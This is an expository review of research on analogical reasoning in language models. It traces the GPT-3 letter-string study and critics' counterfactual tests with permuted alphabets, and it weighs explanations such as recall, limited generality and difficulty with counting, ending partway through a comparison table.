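# Do language models still reason by analogy when the alphabet is permuted or the domain is new?

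## Letter-string problems and the 2023 claim

Analogical reasoning is the ability to see that two situations share a structure even though their parts differ, and to use one to work something out about the other. Mitchell (2001) gives an everyday example in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*. A friend tells you that her flight out of Boston left four hours late and the airline lost her four bags, and you answer "the same thing happened to me", thinking of a two-hour delay in Adelaide and two lost bags. Psychologists regard analogical reasoning as central to how people handle unfamiliar problems, and they use tests of it to measure fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about something new.

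A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers began to debate whether such a network can reason by analogy after *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem about as well as college students, or better, without having been trained on them. The paper circulated in 2022 and appeared in a journal in 2023, the date most later writers use. Much of the debate since then has been about one simple-looking kind of problem: if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?

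Critics soon rewrote these puzzles with the alphabet in a new order. The models' accuracy fell, people's mostly held up, and the two sides still disagree about what the fall means. The answer also matters for theories of human reasoning. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) points out that if analogy can emerge in a generic network as a by-product of learning from text, then theories that people have richer innate structure or special learning signals need stronger evidence than before.

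### A small world for studying sameness

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, settled on letter strings after years of looking for the smallest domain in which good analogies could still be distinguished from bad ones. Hofstadter (1984), in *The Copycat Project*, compared this domain to the ideal gas of physics, which doesn't quite exist in the real world but isolates the properties one wants to study. Hofstadter, later joined by Melanie Mitchell, built the computer program Copycat to solve the puzzles in a way that resembles how people do it. The name comes from the task, which is to be a copycat and do "the same thing" to a different object.

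Each problem has a source, which is a pair of strings that shows a change, and a target, which is a string to change in the same way. Hofstadter insisted on showing the change and never describing it. Saying that "the C turns into a D" would tell solvers how to interpret the change, which they are supposed to work out themselves.

In one problem Hofstadter posed, the source is ABC → ABD and the target is PQR. Most of the people he tried it on quickly chose PQS, using the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" (the next letter of the alphabet). A few chose PQD, using the rule "replace the rightmost letter by D". Fewer still left PQR alone, presumably because their rule was "replace every C by D" and PQR has no C. All three rules fit the source, so logic alone doesn't determine which answer is best. Yet people find one answer much better than the others, and Hofstadter wanted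 to know why.

Mitchell goes through several cases where the favoured rule doesn't work as written. With abc → abd as the source and iijjkk as the target, the literal rule gives iijjkl, which ignores the doubling. Most people answer iijjll, replacing "letter" with "group of letters". With kji as the target, the letters run backwards. Most people change the left end and answer lji, while some change the right end, replace "successor" with "predecessor", and answer kjh. With xyz as the target, the last letter has no successor. Most people wrap around to xya, but Copycat could not, because Hofstadter and Mitchell had denied it a circular alphabet in order to study how a solver gets out of an impasse. Many people find another answer, wyz, insightful. It treats xyz, at the end of the alphabet, as the mirror image of abc, at the beginning, and so changes the leftmost letter to its predecessor.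 Mitchell calls all these moves conceptual slippage.

In *The Copycat Project*, a chapter first published in 1994, Hofstadter and Mitchell (2012) use letters as stand-ins, with "successor" as an idealized version of any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "neighbor of". They excluded arithmetic for the same reason. A problem may use the fact that u comes immediately after t, but not that t comes eleven letters after i, because such facts are too rare in ordinary analogy-making to be worth modelling. The program can use small whole numbers, for example to notice that fgh has three letters, but it tends to avoid larger ones, and five already counts as large. In Mitchell's summary, the analogy-maker has access to each letter's immediate neighbours but not to the fact that S is the nineteenth letter. This restriction matters now because Webb and his co-authors object that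 the critics' reordered alphabets force the solver to count.

### Six transformations and six generalizations

Copycat's problems were chosen by hand for the pressures they put on a solver. Webb and colleagues wanted enough problems for statistical analysis, so they generated theirs in bulk using a set procedure. Each problem is built from one of six transformations, which the source pair demonstrates.

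| Transformation | What happens | Source pair |
|---|---|---|
| Extend sequence | the next letter joins the end | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor | the last letter moves one place on | a b c d → a b c e |
| Predecessor | the first letter moves one place back | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove redundant letter | a repeated letter drops out | a b b c d e → a b c d e |
| Fix sequence | the right letter replaces a stray one | a b c w e → a b c d e |
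| Sort | two swapped letters return to their places | a d c b e → a b c d e |

In a zero-generalization problem, the target is the same kind of string as the source but with different letters. The harder problems add one to three generalizations, which are further differences between source and target. There are six kinds of generalization as well, shown here with the successor source a b c d → a b c e.

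| Generalization | Target | Answer that carries the change over |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to number | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 5 |
| Grouping | i i j j k k l l | i i j j k k m m |
| Longer target | i j k l m n o p | i j k l m n o q |
| Reversed order | l k j i | m k j i |
| Interleaved distractor | i x j x k x l x | i x j x k x m x |
| Larger interval | i k m o | i k m q |

Most of these variations appear in Hofstadter's 1984 list of targets, which includes a grouped string (AAABBBCCC), a reversed one (RQP), one with interleaved x's (PXQXRX) and one longer than its source. The larger interval fits the original rules less well, because it needs a relation that skips a letter, and Mitchell's analogy-maker represents only relations between immediate neighbours.

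In one example of a zero-generalization problem, the source is a b c w e → a b c d e and the target is i j q l m. Only the fourth letter of the source changes, from w to d. "Replace w by d" describes the change, but the target has no w. "Replace the fourth letter by d" also describes it, but would turn the target into i j q d m, which is not an alphabetical run. A description that suits both source and target is "replace the letter that is out of place in the alphabetical run with the one that belongs there." The recipe picks the position of the stray letter separately for source and target. In the target, the stray letter is q, in third place, and the letter that belongs between j and l is k, so the answer is i j k l m.

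For a three-generalization problem, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give a b c → a b d with the target l l x k k x j j x i i x. The source is the plain successor change. The target differs from it by grouping, reversed order and interleaved distractors, and a solver has to deal with all of them:

1. Set the x's aside as filler, which leaves l l k k j j i i.
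2. Treat each doubled letter as one unit, which leaves l k j i.
3. Notice that the run goes up from right to left, so that its last member is the l at the left-hand end.
4. Replace that unit by its successor, so that l l becomes m m, and put the filler back.

The result is m m x k k x j j x i i x. Someone who reads the target from left to right as a descending run will change the other end and write l l x k k x j j x h h x. Mitchell describes the same split for kji. "Correct" here therefore means the answer the designers had in mind. Lewis and Mitchell likewise say that the 2023 problem set's designers used their own intuitions to decide which answers show abstract analogical reasoning.

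### What the 2023 experiment found

Webb and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings of its answers. They gave it 300 problems at each level from zero to three generalizations. Each prompt began with the line "Let's try to complete the pattern:", followed by the problem in square brackets, with an opening bracket where the answer should go. They set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from the model's choice of words, and cut off its output at the first closing bracket. The test was zero-shot, meaning the model had no training on the task and saw no other solved problems in the prompt.

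The human participants were 57 UCLA undergraduates, who took the test online for course credit. They first received instructions and one example, which used none of the transformations in the test. Each then solved 28 problems in random order, six at each level and four with everyday words. Both groups had to produce their answers, so guessing could add almost nothing to their scores.

GPT-3 did better than the students, with an odds ratio of 1.76 in its favour (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 2.31). An odds ratio compares right answers per wrong answer in the two groups; if the students had got exactly half the problems right, a ratio of 1.76 would put GPT-3 at about 64 per cent. Its lead came mainly from the zero-generalization problems, which are the easiest because the target looks most like the source. Each additional generalization multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.51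 for GPT-3 and by 0.66 for the students.

Webb and colleagues also asked whether the same problems were hard for the model and the students. Six transformations combined with every choice of zero to three generalizations make 252 subtypes, and 41 of these had at least five attempts from both the model and the students. Across those 41, their accuracies correlated at 0.7. That is a strong resemblance, and elsewhere in the paper Webb and colleagues emphasize such patterns and compare them with known features of human analogy-making. But it would be risky to infer from the correlation that the model and the students used the same method.

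 Longer and messier strings are harder for almost any solver, whatever goes on inside it.

GPT-3's scores also depended on how the problem was worded. It did worse without the introductory line, and worse when the problem was written as an if-then sentence that stopped where the answer should go. In both formats it still scored within one standard deviation of the human average, and its pattern of errors still correlated with the students' (0.6 and 0.76). The headline comparison uses the format in which GPT-3 scored highest, out of the three that Webb and colleagues report.

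In the last part of the test, the source used letters but the target used words in a natural order. For example, if a b c → a b d, then cold cool warm becomes cold cool hot. Webb and colleagues built the targets from five ordered lists: temperatures from cold to hot, attitudes from love to hate, playing cards from jack to ace, American coins from penny to quarter, and units of time from second to day.

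They used only the extension, successor, predecessor and sorting transformations, and added no other generalizations. GPT-3 did well, though its performance varied across transformations, and they concluded that it had an abstract notion of successorship that it could transfer from letters to temperatures. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only five lists, some of which are stock sequences that must appear in that order all over the web.

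Letter strings were one of four kinds of problem in the paper, along with number grids called digit matrices, word pairs and short stories. From the results on all four, the paper concluded that GPT-3 "appears to display an emergent ability to reason by analogy", where "emergent" means that the ability arose without anyone training for it. It described a very general capacity to identify relational patterns and extend them to new cases. It also listed limits. GPT-3 had no long-term memory to search for useful past cases, reasoned badly about physical objects, and was weak at comparing the causal structure of unlike stories. The paper left open how GPT-3 solved the problems. The variety of its training text might have forced it to develop something like human analogical mapping, or its scale might have let it solve whole problems at once, in a way no person could. Critics have attacked the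 inference from GPT-3's performance to a general capacity for analogy.

### Repeating the experiment

The published scores for the model have replicated well. Lewis and Mitchell retested text-davinci-003 on the original kinds of letter-string problem and got similar scores. The later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3, which Lewis and Mitchell tentatively attributed to fine-tuning that had taken those models further from plain text completion.

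The human side of the comparison is less certain. Lewis and Mitchell recruited participants through Prolific, an online research panel, and paid them only if they passed attention checks. These participants scored higher than the UCLA students on zero-generalization problems and about the same on the rest. *Response* (2023), a comment by Damian Hodel and Jevin West on the original paper, also reports marginally higher accuracy from a group of University of Washington undergraduates. Since GPT-3's lead came mainly from the zero-generalization problems, higher human scores on them reduce that lead. The results are still clearly consistent with GPT-3 doing about as well as people, but whether it does better depends on which people are tested.

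De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the original study with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weights model, in a paper with the same title, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used the same digit matrices and letter strings, and enlarged the set of stories to gain statistical power. The effects for digit matrices and stories had the same sign as in the original study and were statistically significant. On letter strings, Mixtral did not surpass the human baseline. This doesn't contradict the GPT-3 scores, which concern another model, but it suggests that the lead over humans on letter strings was less general than the lead on digit matrices.

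All of these models are now old. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on letter strings, alongside children and adults, and even those models now have successors. The 2023 scores are therefore weak evidence of what a current system can do, but the question of how to interpret them arises again whenever a new model does well on this kind of test.

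### Three ways to get the right answer

Webb and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model extracts an abstract rule from the source, something like "the last item moves one step along the order", and applies it to new material. On this interpretation, the same rule works for any items and any ordering.

A second reading is that GPT-3 relied on recall, which Webb (2025), replying with colleagues to the critics, describes as "approximate retrieval", the mimicry of similar materials in the training data. Webb and colleagues wrote the problems for the study, so nobody supposes that GPT-3 had memorized them, but its training data may have included web pages that discuss letter-string analogies. The team asked GPT-3 to describe such problems or give examples, and found no sign of familiarity in its replies. Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example of a "copycat problem", using the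 domain's own name, and printed its reply. Neither probe can settle much, because a model may have absorbed the pattern of a puzzle it can't name, and may work out new cases properly even if it can recite an example.

On the third reading, the model has a genuine procedure, but it works only on the familiar alphabet. The model can find what comes after l because it has often seen the alphabet written in order, but it has no general operation for finding the next item in whatever order it is given. Much of the problem set is compatible with this reading. In four of the six transformations (extend, remove, fix and sort), the right answer to a zero-generalization problem is an unbroken stretch of the alphabet. For three of those, a solver could ignore the source entirely, tidy the target into alphabetical order and be marked correct. People could take the same shortcut. Successor and predecessor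 problems are better protected, since reciting the alphabet does not produce an answer like i j k m.

Webb and colleagues also tested code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on program code. It did well on letter strings and digit matrices but scored close to chance on analogies between words. They think the code training explains both results, because the two artificial tasks have the regular structure of code. If they are right, skill at letter strings does not guarantee skill at analogy in general, at least in that model. The word lists are some evidence of a more general skill, since a procedure based only on the alphabet could not handle a list such as "cold cool warm".

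With the ordinary alphabet, the three readings mostly predict the same answers, so more problems of the same kind would not separate them, but changing the alphabet might. A solver with an abstract rule should handle any order it can learn from the prompt. One that relies on recall should get worse as the problems move away from familiar text, and one with an alphabet-bound procedure should mistakenly continue the old order where the new one applies. Lewis and Mitchell base their tests on the first contrast. They expect a solver with robust abstract reasoning to score about the same on the original problems and the variants, and one that relies on shortcuts or similarity to training data to score substantially lower on the variants. This inference is safe only if the variants don't also require something else the model is bad at.

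## What happens when the alphabet is permuted

Critics began changing the alphabet because they could not check what was in GPT-3's training data. Webb and colleagues had called its performance zero-shot. In *Response*, Hodel and West take this to mean that both the problems and their variants are entirely new to the model, and they doubt that the letter strings meet this standard. In the 2023 paper's review file, Webb and colleagues had conceded that GPT-3 might have trained on other letter-string problems, because "these problems are discussed on a number of webpages". Hodel and West also quote Webb's comment to *MIT Technology Review* about test items that appear in the training data: "I think we really can't conclude much of anything."

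Hodel and West argue that anyone who claims a model can reason by analogy should at the very least show that the problems and their variations are absent from its training data. They admit that this is close to impossible for GPT-3, since many researchers have no access to its training data and could hardly confirm such an absence if they did. But they don't think this difficulty justifies making the claim without the evidence.

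Training data may also explain why, in 2023, GPT-3 and the students both did worse as the problems became more complex. People find complex problems hard, so they may have written fewer solutions to them, and a model that learned from those solutions would then have trouble with the same problems. The model could therefore show the same pattern of difficulty as people without solving the problems the way they do, though nobody has tested this explanation.

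Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that they had designed many of the 2023 materials from scratch so that the problems would not resemble anything common on the internet. The digit matrices were a completely new task, and the problems that apply a change seen in letters to words such as "cold cool warm" were also new. They consider it implausible that these materials, or close variants of them, were online before the study.

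This is a good answer to the suspicion that GPT-3 had seen the test items, but it is weaker for ordinary letter strings, because Hofstadter published the basic puzzle and most of its variations in 1984. The two sides also mean different things by "zero-shot". Webb and colleagues mean no training on the task and no solved examples, which still allows a good deal of help from similar text. Hardly any test of a model trained on the web could meet Hodel and West's standard. Since nobody can search the training data thoroughly enough to settle the matter, a more promising approach is to write problems whose answers no web page could supply.

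### The same procedure under a new convention

*Reasoning or Reciting* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, set out the logic of this approach. Wu and colleagues take a familiar task and change one condition that people normally assume, but keep the general reasoning procedure the same. They call the result a counterfactual task. In base-nine addition, for example, carrying works as it does in base ten, but 5 + 6 is written 12, so a sum remembered from base ten gives the wrong answer.

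Lewis and Mitchell's test assumes that a solver with a general procedure should do equally well on the familiar and counterfactual versions of a task. The test follows a paper by Wu and colleagues, who compared the two versions using GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on tasks that included deductive reasoning, code generation, drawing and spatial reasoning. The models beat chance on most of the counterfactual tasks, which Wu and colleagues count as some degree of generalization. But the models did worse than on the familiar versions, so they conclude that the models' ability rests "at least in part" on behaviour tied to the usual conditions. This modest conclusion allows a model to have both a general procedure and a set of habits.

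For letter strings, the obvious convention to change is alphabetical order. Hodel and West shuffled the 26 letters into this order, printed here in groups of five for easier reading:

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

Only two pairs, x y and o p, follow each other as they do in the ordinary alphabet, and two more, l k and r q, are ordinary neighbours in reverse. The prompt began with "Use this fictional alphabet" and the list, then used the same format as in 2023. In one successor problem at interval 1, the source is x y l k → x y l w and the target is j r q a.

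1. Only the last letter of the source changes, from k to w.
2. In the list, w comes immediately after k, so the last letter has moved one place on. (In the ordinary alphabet, k to w is a jump of twelve places and suggests no particular rule.)
3. The target j r q a is also an unbroken run in the list.
4. The letter after a is h, so the answer is j r q h.

A solver who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will write j r q b instead, because b normally follows a.

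At interval 2, the source is x y l k → x y l b. The list has w between k and b, so the last letter moves two places. For the target t n j r, the solver has to skip q and replace r with a, which gives t n j a.

Hodel and West added the larger interval to rule out the possibility that GPT-3 was only reproducing the sequence of letters in its prompt. An "extend sequence" problem at interval 1 could be solved this way. The answer to t n j r is t n j r q, and those five letters are next to each other in the alphabet at the top of the prompt. At interval 2 the correct answer is t n j r a, which doesn't appear as a run in that alphabet.

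The "remove redundant letter", "fix sequence" and "sort" problems have no single letter to move further, so Hodel and West spread out the whole string. For example, x l w f t consists of every second letter in a stretch of the shuffled alphabet. They changed both the source and the target, which keeps the problems comparable with the zero-generalization problems of 2023.

### Two changes at once

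Hodel and West ran these problems on text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 used in the original study, with 50 problems for each transformation. They also tested 121 University of Washington undergraduates for comparison, who took part for course credit. Each student solved 18 problems, one for each transformation in each of three settings: the original problems, the ordinary alphabet at interval 2, and the shuffled alphabet at interval 2. Hodel and West adapted instructions that Webb had given them, adding an example to introduce the shuffled alphabet.

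The students did about equally well in all three settings. GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent on four of the six transformations when the problems used both the new alphabet and the larger interval. Because that condition combines two changes, the result doesn't isolate the effect of either one.

| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | The 2023 problems, which serve as the baseline for GPT-3 and the students | GPT-3 falls significantly on every transformation except "remove redundant letter"; the students stay near their baseline |
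| Permuted alphabet | GPT-3 scores below its baseline; no students took these problems | GPT-3 scores below 10 per cent on "extend", "successor", "predecessor" and "fix", and near its earlier level on "remove" and "sort"; the students stay near their baseline |

The near-zero scores come from the bottom right cell, where two things differ from the baseline. The permuted alphabet can't fully explain them, because GPT-3 also had trouble with problems in the top right cell, which use the usual alphabetical order. An example is a b c d → a b c f, with i j k l as its target. The trouble could be a sign that GPT-3 relies on recall, since a string like i j k n must be rare on the web, but it could equally come from difficulty with skipping a letter.

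The bottom left cell shows the effect of the new alphabet alone. Hodel and West gave these problems only to GPT-3, to check that it could process the shuffled order at all. GPT-3 lost accuracy here too, but the paper's text and graph caption are inconsistent about where. According to the text, it kept at least 30 per cent of its original level on everything except "predecessor". According to the caption, it stayed above 20 per cent on everything except "remove redundant letter" and "sort". The caption's exceptions are hard to believe, because GPT-3 held up on those two transformations even when the interval was also larger. Either way, GPT-3 lost accuracy on "successor" problems in the new alphabet but still solved some, and adding the larger interval brought its accuracy close to zero.

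Hodel and West also tested GPT-3 on the original strings with the ordinary alphabet, but opened the prompt with "Use this fictional alphabet", followed by the letters from a to z. GPT-3 scored lower than it did without this sentence. It was therefore sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and some of the loss in the permuted conditions may have come from the extra sentence.

Hodel and West explain GPT-3's relative success on "remove redundant letter" and "sort" by noting that neither requires the solver to produce a letter that isn't already in the string. Unlike removing a repeated letter, though, sorting does require the alphabet, since the solver has to know that t precedes j in the new order to turn j t q h g into t j q h g. If GPT-3 really sorted such strings about as well as ordinary ones, it was making some use of the listed alphabet. This evidence is thin, however, because the caption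 to another of their graphs names "remove redundant letter" as the only transformation without a significant decline.

Before Hodel and West tested any people, they showed Webb the GPT-3 results, and he expected the modified problems to be much harder for people as well. The 121 students they tested did not find them much harder. Webb and colleagues later ran their own experiment in the same shuffled alphabet with people recruited through Prolific. The 97 people at interval 2 did significantly worse than the 99 at interval 1.

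Preparation may explain the difference. Hodel and West's students met every transformation in three settings and had seen an example in the new alphabet. The people in the later experiment solved only six problems, and their example did not use the new alphabet. The larger interval therefore seems to add difficulty for unprepared people too, and the bottom left cell seems to be the fairest test of the alphabet's effect alone.

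Both sides accept that models do badly on these problems. GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the people in Webb and colleagues' experiment. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), the journal version of their reply, reports that GPT-4's accuracy was 21.7 per cent when it could not run code.

### Moving two letters, or twenty

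In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) kept the interval at 1 and changed only the order of the letters. They made seven alphabets at each of four levels, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place. For each alphabet, they wrote ten zero-generalization problems for each of the six transformations, or 420 problems per level. Another 420 problems used the ordinary alphabet.

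One of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets exchanges only b and u, so it begins a u c d e f g, ends s t b v w x y z, and keeps most of the familiar sequence. For their comprehension checks, they counted the neighbouring pairs in each set of seven alphabets, and these counts show how much each level of permutation disturbs the order.

| Letters moved | Neighbouring pairs that include a moved letter (of 175) | Share |
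|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 16% |
| 5 | 62 | 35% |
| 10 | 111 | 63% |
| 20 | 164 | 94% |

A string of four or five letters is more likely than a single pair to include a moved letter, but when only two letters are moved, many strings still include none. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample prompt, the source is a u c d → a u c e and the target is i j k l. The answer is i j k m, as it would be in the ordinary alphabet. A solver that ignored the new alphabet could therefore do fairly well with two letters moved, but with twenty moved it would get very little right apart from the "remove redundant letter" problems.

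Lewis and Mitchell put the "fictional alphabet" sentence and the list of letters in every prompt, including those for the ordinary alphabet, so the sentence cannot account for any difference between alphabets. They tried three prompt formats and used Hodel and West's, which gave the models their best scores. They had modelled one of the rejected formats on the instructions for their human participants, including a solved example, but it did not help the models.

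The human answers on these problems came from 136 people on Prolific, two of whom failed the attention checks. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant however many letters Lewis and Mitchell moved. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below people on every kind of alphabet, including the ordinary one. Their accuracy was lower on permuted alphabets and dropped sharply again when symbols replaced the letters. Lewis and Mitchell show the accuracy at each level only in graphs, but they print the averages over all alphabets, which were 75.4 per cent for people, 48.8 for GPT-3, and lower for the newer chat models, GPT-4 (45.2) and GPT-3.5 (35.0).

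These averages include the symbol problems, which account for 268 of the 1,876 human answers but only 40 of the 2,140 answers from each model. This mismatch is too small to explain the gap. Even if people had solved every symbol problem and GPT-3 had solved none, people would have scored about 71 per cent on the letter problems and GPT-3 about 50 per cent. However, the averages also include problems in the ordinary alphabet, so they compare only overall performance. The evidence that permuting matters is the difference in trend, with people's scores holding steady while the models' scores fall.

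Lewis and Mitchell found a clear difference between people and models on nearly every transformation. The exceptions were "extend sequence" and, for GPT-3, "remove redundant letter". Hodel and West had found that GPT-3 could barely extend sequences in a shuffled alphabet. The results probably differ because Lewis and Mitchell used interval 1, while Hodel and West used interval 2. At interval 1, the model can find the target sequence in the alphabet at the top of the prompt and copy the next letter, which doesn't work at interval 2. If this is right, the good scores on "extend sequence" are weaker evidence of analogy than they seem.

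### Harder problems and smaller gaps

For the journal version, Lewis and Mitchell raised the number of people recruited to 263 and added problems with one, two and three generalizations in the same alphabets. The gap between people and models mostly shrank. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the alphabets tested.

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
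| 0 | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| 1 | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

With one generalization, GPT-3's average is close to people's largely because the two averages cover different problems. The human figure includes 300 answers to symbol problems, on which people's accuracy dropped substantially. GPT-3's figure includes none, because OpenAI withdrew the model before Lewis and Mitchell could run them. If people had got all the symbol problems wrong, they would have scored about 50 per cent on the letters. Their score on letters alone must therefore lie between 36 and 50 per cent, which gives them a wider lead over GPT-3. The rows for two and three generalizations contain no symbol problems, so the comparison there is cleaner.

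Low starting scores explain most of the remaining results. A model that solves one problem in six with the ordinary alphabet can't do much worse when the alphabet changes. On problems with three generalizations, the scores of both people and models were poor and roughly constant across all the alphabets. If we applied Lewis and Mitchell's test for robust reasoning mechanically, we would call GPT-3.5 robust on the problems it nearly always gets wrong. The test is informative only where a solver does well with the ordinary alphabet, which for these models means the zero-generalization problems.

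Some of the harder problems also depend less on the order of the alphabet. In a "letter to number" problem, the target is a run of digits, such as 1 2 3 4, so the solver needs the new order only to interpret the source. The smaller gap on hard problems is therefore not evidence that models handle a permuted alphabet better when the analogy is more abstract.

### From a fall in accuracy to its cause

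Hodel and West conclude that the explanation for GPT-3's earlier success "resides in the training data". Lewis and Mitchell wrote more cautiously in 2024 that the success may be due more to similar sequences in the training data than to abstract analogy.

Whatever caused the fall in accuracy, it shows that GPT-3, given a short prompt and no room to work through the problem, was not applying a single procedure that works equally well for any alphabetical order. Its ability weakened when b and u swapped places, so it was less general than Webb and colleagues had claimed. This conclusion applies only to the older models and the style of prompt that the critics tested.

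Pure recall doesn't explain the results well either. In Hodel and West's alphabet at interval 1, GPT-3 still solved a fair share of the "successor" problems. A string such as j r q h is very unlikely to appear in training data, and it doesn't appear as a run in the prompt, where the letter a comes between q and h. To produce it, the model had to look up a letter's neighbour in the list and put it in the right place. It did this unreliably, which fits Wu and colleagues' "at least in part" much better than it fits a choice between reasoning and reciting.

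Several explanations could account for the unreliability. GPT-3 may have learned a procedure for the ordinary alphabet that it could only partly transfer to another. It may have been able to use any order in principle but kept slipping back into the ordinary one. Lewis and Mitchell found that some wrong answers from GPT-3 and GPT-4 followed the ordinary alphabet, but this was only one kind of mistake among many. Or the model may have understood the analogy but failed at a side task, which Webb and colleagues argue is counting. Any of these would lower the total score, so the score alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

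The critics' main answer to the suggestion that the new problems are simply harder is that people's performance stays steady. This shows that permuting the alphabet adds little difficulty for people, but it may still add difficulty for a language model, whose strengths and weaknesses may differ from people's. Hodel and West also argue that nobody has shown that tests designed for people measure the same thing in language models. If that makes GPT-3's success on such a test hard to interpret, it makes its failure on a variant hard to interpret too. Their argument is consistent with using the human results only to confirm that the problems are reasonable, as they do, but it doesn't support tracing GPT-3's failure to its training data.

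People's scores in the same experiments are a useful check on the inference. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, people dropped from 75 per cent on zero-generalization problems to 36 per cent with one generalization, or to at most 50 per cent if the symbols are left out. We conclude that the harder problems require something more, not that people had been reciting the easy answers. The critics can fairly reply that a generalization is meant to make a problem harder and a permutation is not. But then their argument depends on whether permuting the alphabet leaves the difficulty unchanged for a model, which Webb and colleagues deny.

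The critics' case is strongest as a claim about robustness, and Lewis and Mitchell have moved in that direction. In the journal version of their paper, they allow that the models may have some capability for abstract reasoning and acknowledge that people also do better with familiar content. The preprint's title referred to large language models in general, while the published article is called *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. The models' accuracy fell and people's did not, which is enough to show that these models were less robust than people on simple letter strings. Showing that the models had been relying on recall would also require holding the new alphabet fixed and finding out which step of the problem goes wrong.

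## Whether the permuted problems require counting

Webb and colleagues believe that counting is the step that goes wrong. They argue that to use a permuted alphabet, a solver has to convert letters into their position numbers, which means counting precisely along a list, and language models are well known to count badly. GPT-4's failures might therefore reflect only "a specific difficulty with problems that require counting" and be no evidence about whether it can reason by analogy.

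Lewis and Mitchell illustrate the argument with the source b f z t → b f z n and the target p d i c. In Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, b f z t are letters 6 to 9 and n is letter 10, so the last letter moves forward one place. The target letters are letters 21 to 24 and letter 25 is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who counts positions could understand that the last letter moves forward one place but lose count around the twentieth letter and write the wrong answer.

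Webb and colleagues suggest that the models' trouble with counting may be related to a limit in people, who can tell at a glance how many dots are on a screen only when there are few, an ability psychologists call subitizing. The comparison fits position numbers such as 24, which are far too large to take in at a glance, but it does less to explain why a model would miss an interval of one or two.

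### Failing a test for the wrong reason

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Webb and colleagues take the idea from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), whose title states its thesis. GPT-4 is not a small model, but the same reasoning could apply to any solver that is weak at an auxiliary task.

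Researchers who study young children or animals often face this problem. A child who can't read yet will fail a written arithmetic test, however much she knows about numbers. Webb and colleagues draw this comparison and add that human thinking consists of separate processes that work together. Someone who can see how a string of letters changes can nearly always find the next letter in a list too, so a test for people can assume the second skill. A language model developed very differently, so there is no particular reason to expect its skills to occur in the same combinations.

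Hodel and West write in *Response* that adults would probably score higher than children on these problems, but nobody would conclude that the children can't reason by analogy. They were criticizing Webb and colleagues for treating human-level scores as evidence of reasoning, but their point also implies that a model's scoring below adults doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

Any failure can be blamed on a side task, so this explanation is convincing only if the problems really involve the side task, the model is bad at it when tested on it alone, and the model does better when something else handles it. Webb and colleagues tested the last of these by letting GPT-4 run code, and it then did about as well as people.

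### What each transformation needs from the alphabet

The six transformations use the order of the alphabet in different ways, and one of them doesn't use it at all.

| Transformation | Needed at interval 1 | Needed at interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove redundant letter | nothing | nothing |
| Extend sequence | the letter after the last one | the letter two after the last one |
| Successor | the letter after the last one | the letter two after the last one |
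| Predecessor | the letter before the first one | the letter two before the first one |
| Fix sequence | where the run breaks, then one neighbour | the spacing of the run, where it breaks, then a letter two places away |
| Sort | the order in which five letters occur | the order in which five letters occur |

A solver can do all of this without position numbers. At interval 2, it can look up a letter's neighbour and then that neighbour's neighbour. In one of Hodel and West's "predecessor" problems, the first letter of n j r q has to move back two places. The letter before n in their alphabet is t, and the letter before t is z, so the answer is z j r q.

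A solver can sort the five letters without comparing their numerical ranks, by reading through the permuted alphabet and writing down each letter of the string as it appears. For the target j t q h g, this gives t j q h g, which is the answer.

"Fix sequence" at interval 2 takes the most work. The target t j p h g should consist of every second letter in a stretch of the alphabet:

1. From t to j is two places, and so is from h to g, which gives the spacing.
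2. The letter p is nowhere near j or h, so p is the stray.
3. Two places after j is q.
4. Two places after q is h, which confirms that q belongs there. The answer is t j q h g.

The solver never has to count past two, but it must look things up several times and keep track of the results. An interval of 2 also makes the source harder to read, since the solver has to notice that the letter has moved two places rather than one.

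### Three explanations and their predictions

The need to count is only one possible reason for the models' lower accuracy. They may lack any general notion of order and have only a procedure tied to the alphabet they know. Or they may have a general procedure, but the familiar alphabet keeps interfering with it, so that they give b as the letter after a even when the prompt puts h there.

Other research gives some reason to take interference seriously. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four other models on tasks that put them in improbable situations. Most of these tasks, such as a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, have a simple procedure that stays the same when the task changes. Lewis and Mitchell cite this paper among several showing that models do worse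 on versions of a task that are probably rare in their training data.

The three explanations make different predictions about which problems should suffer.

| Problems | Counting fails | No general notion of order | The familiar alphabet interferes | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
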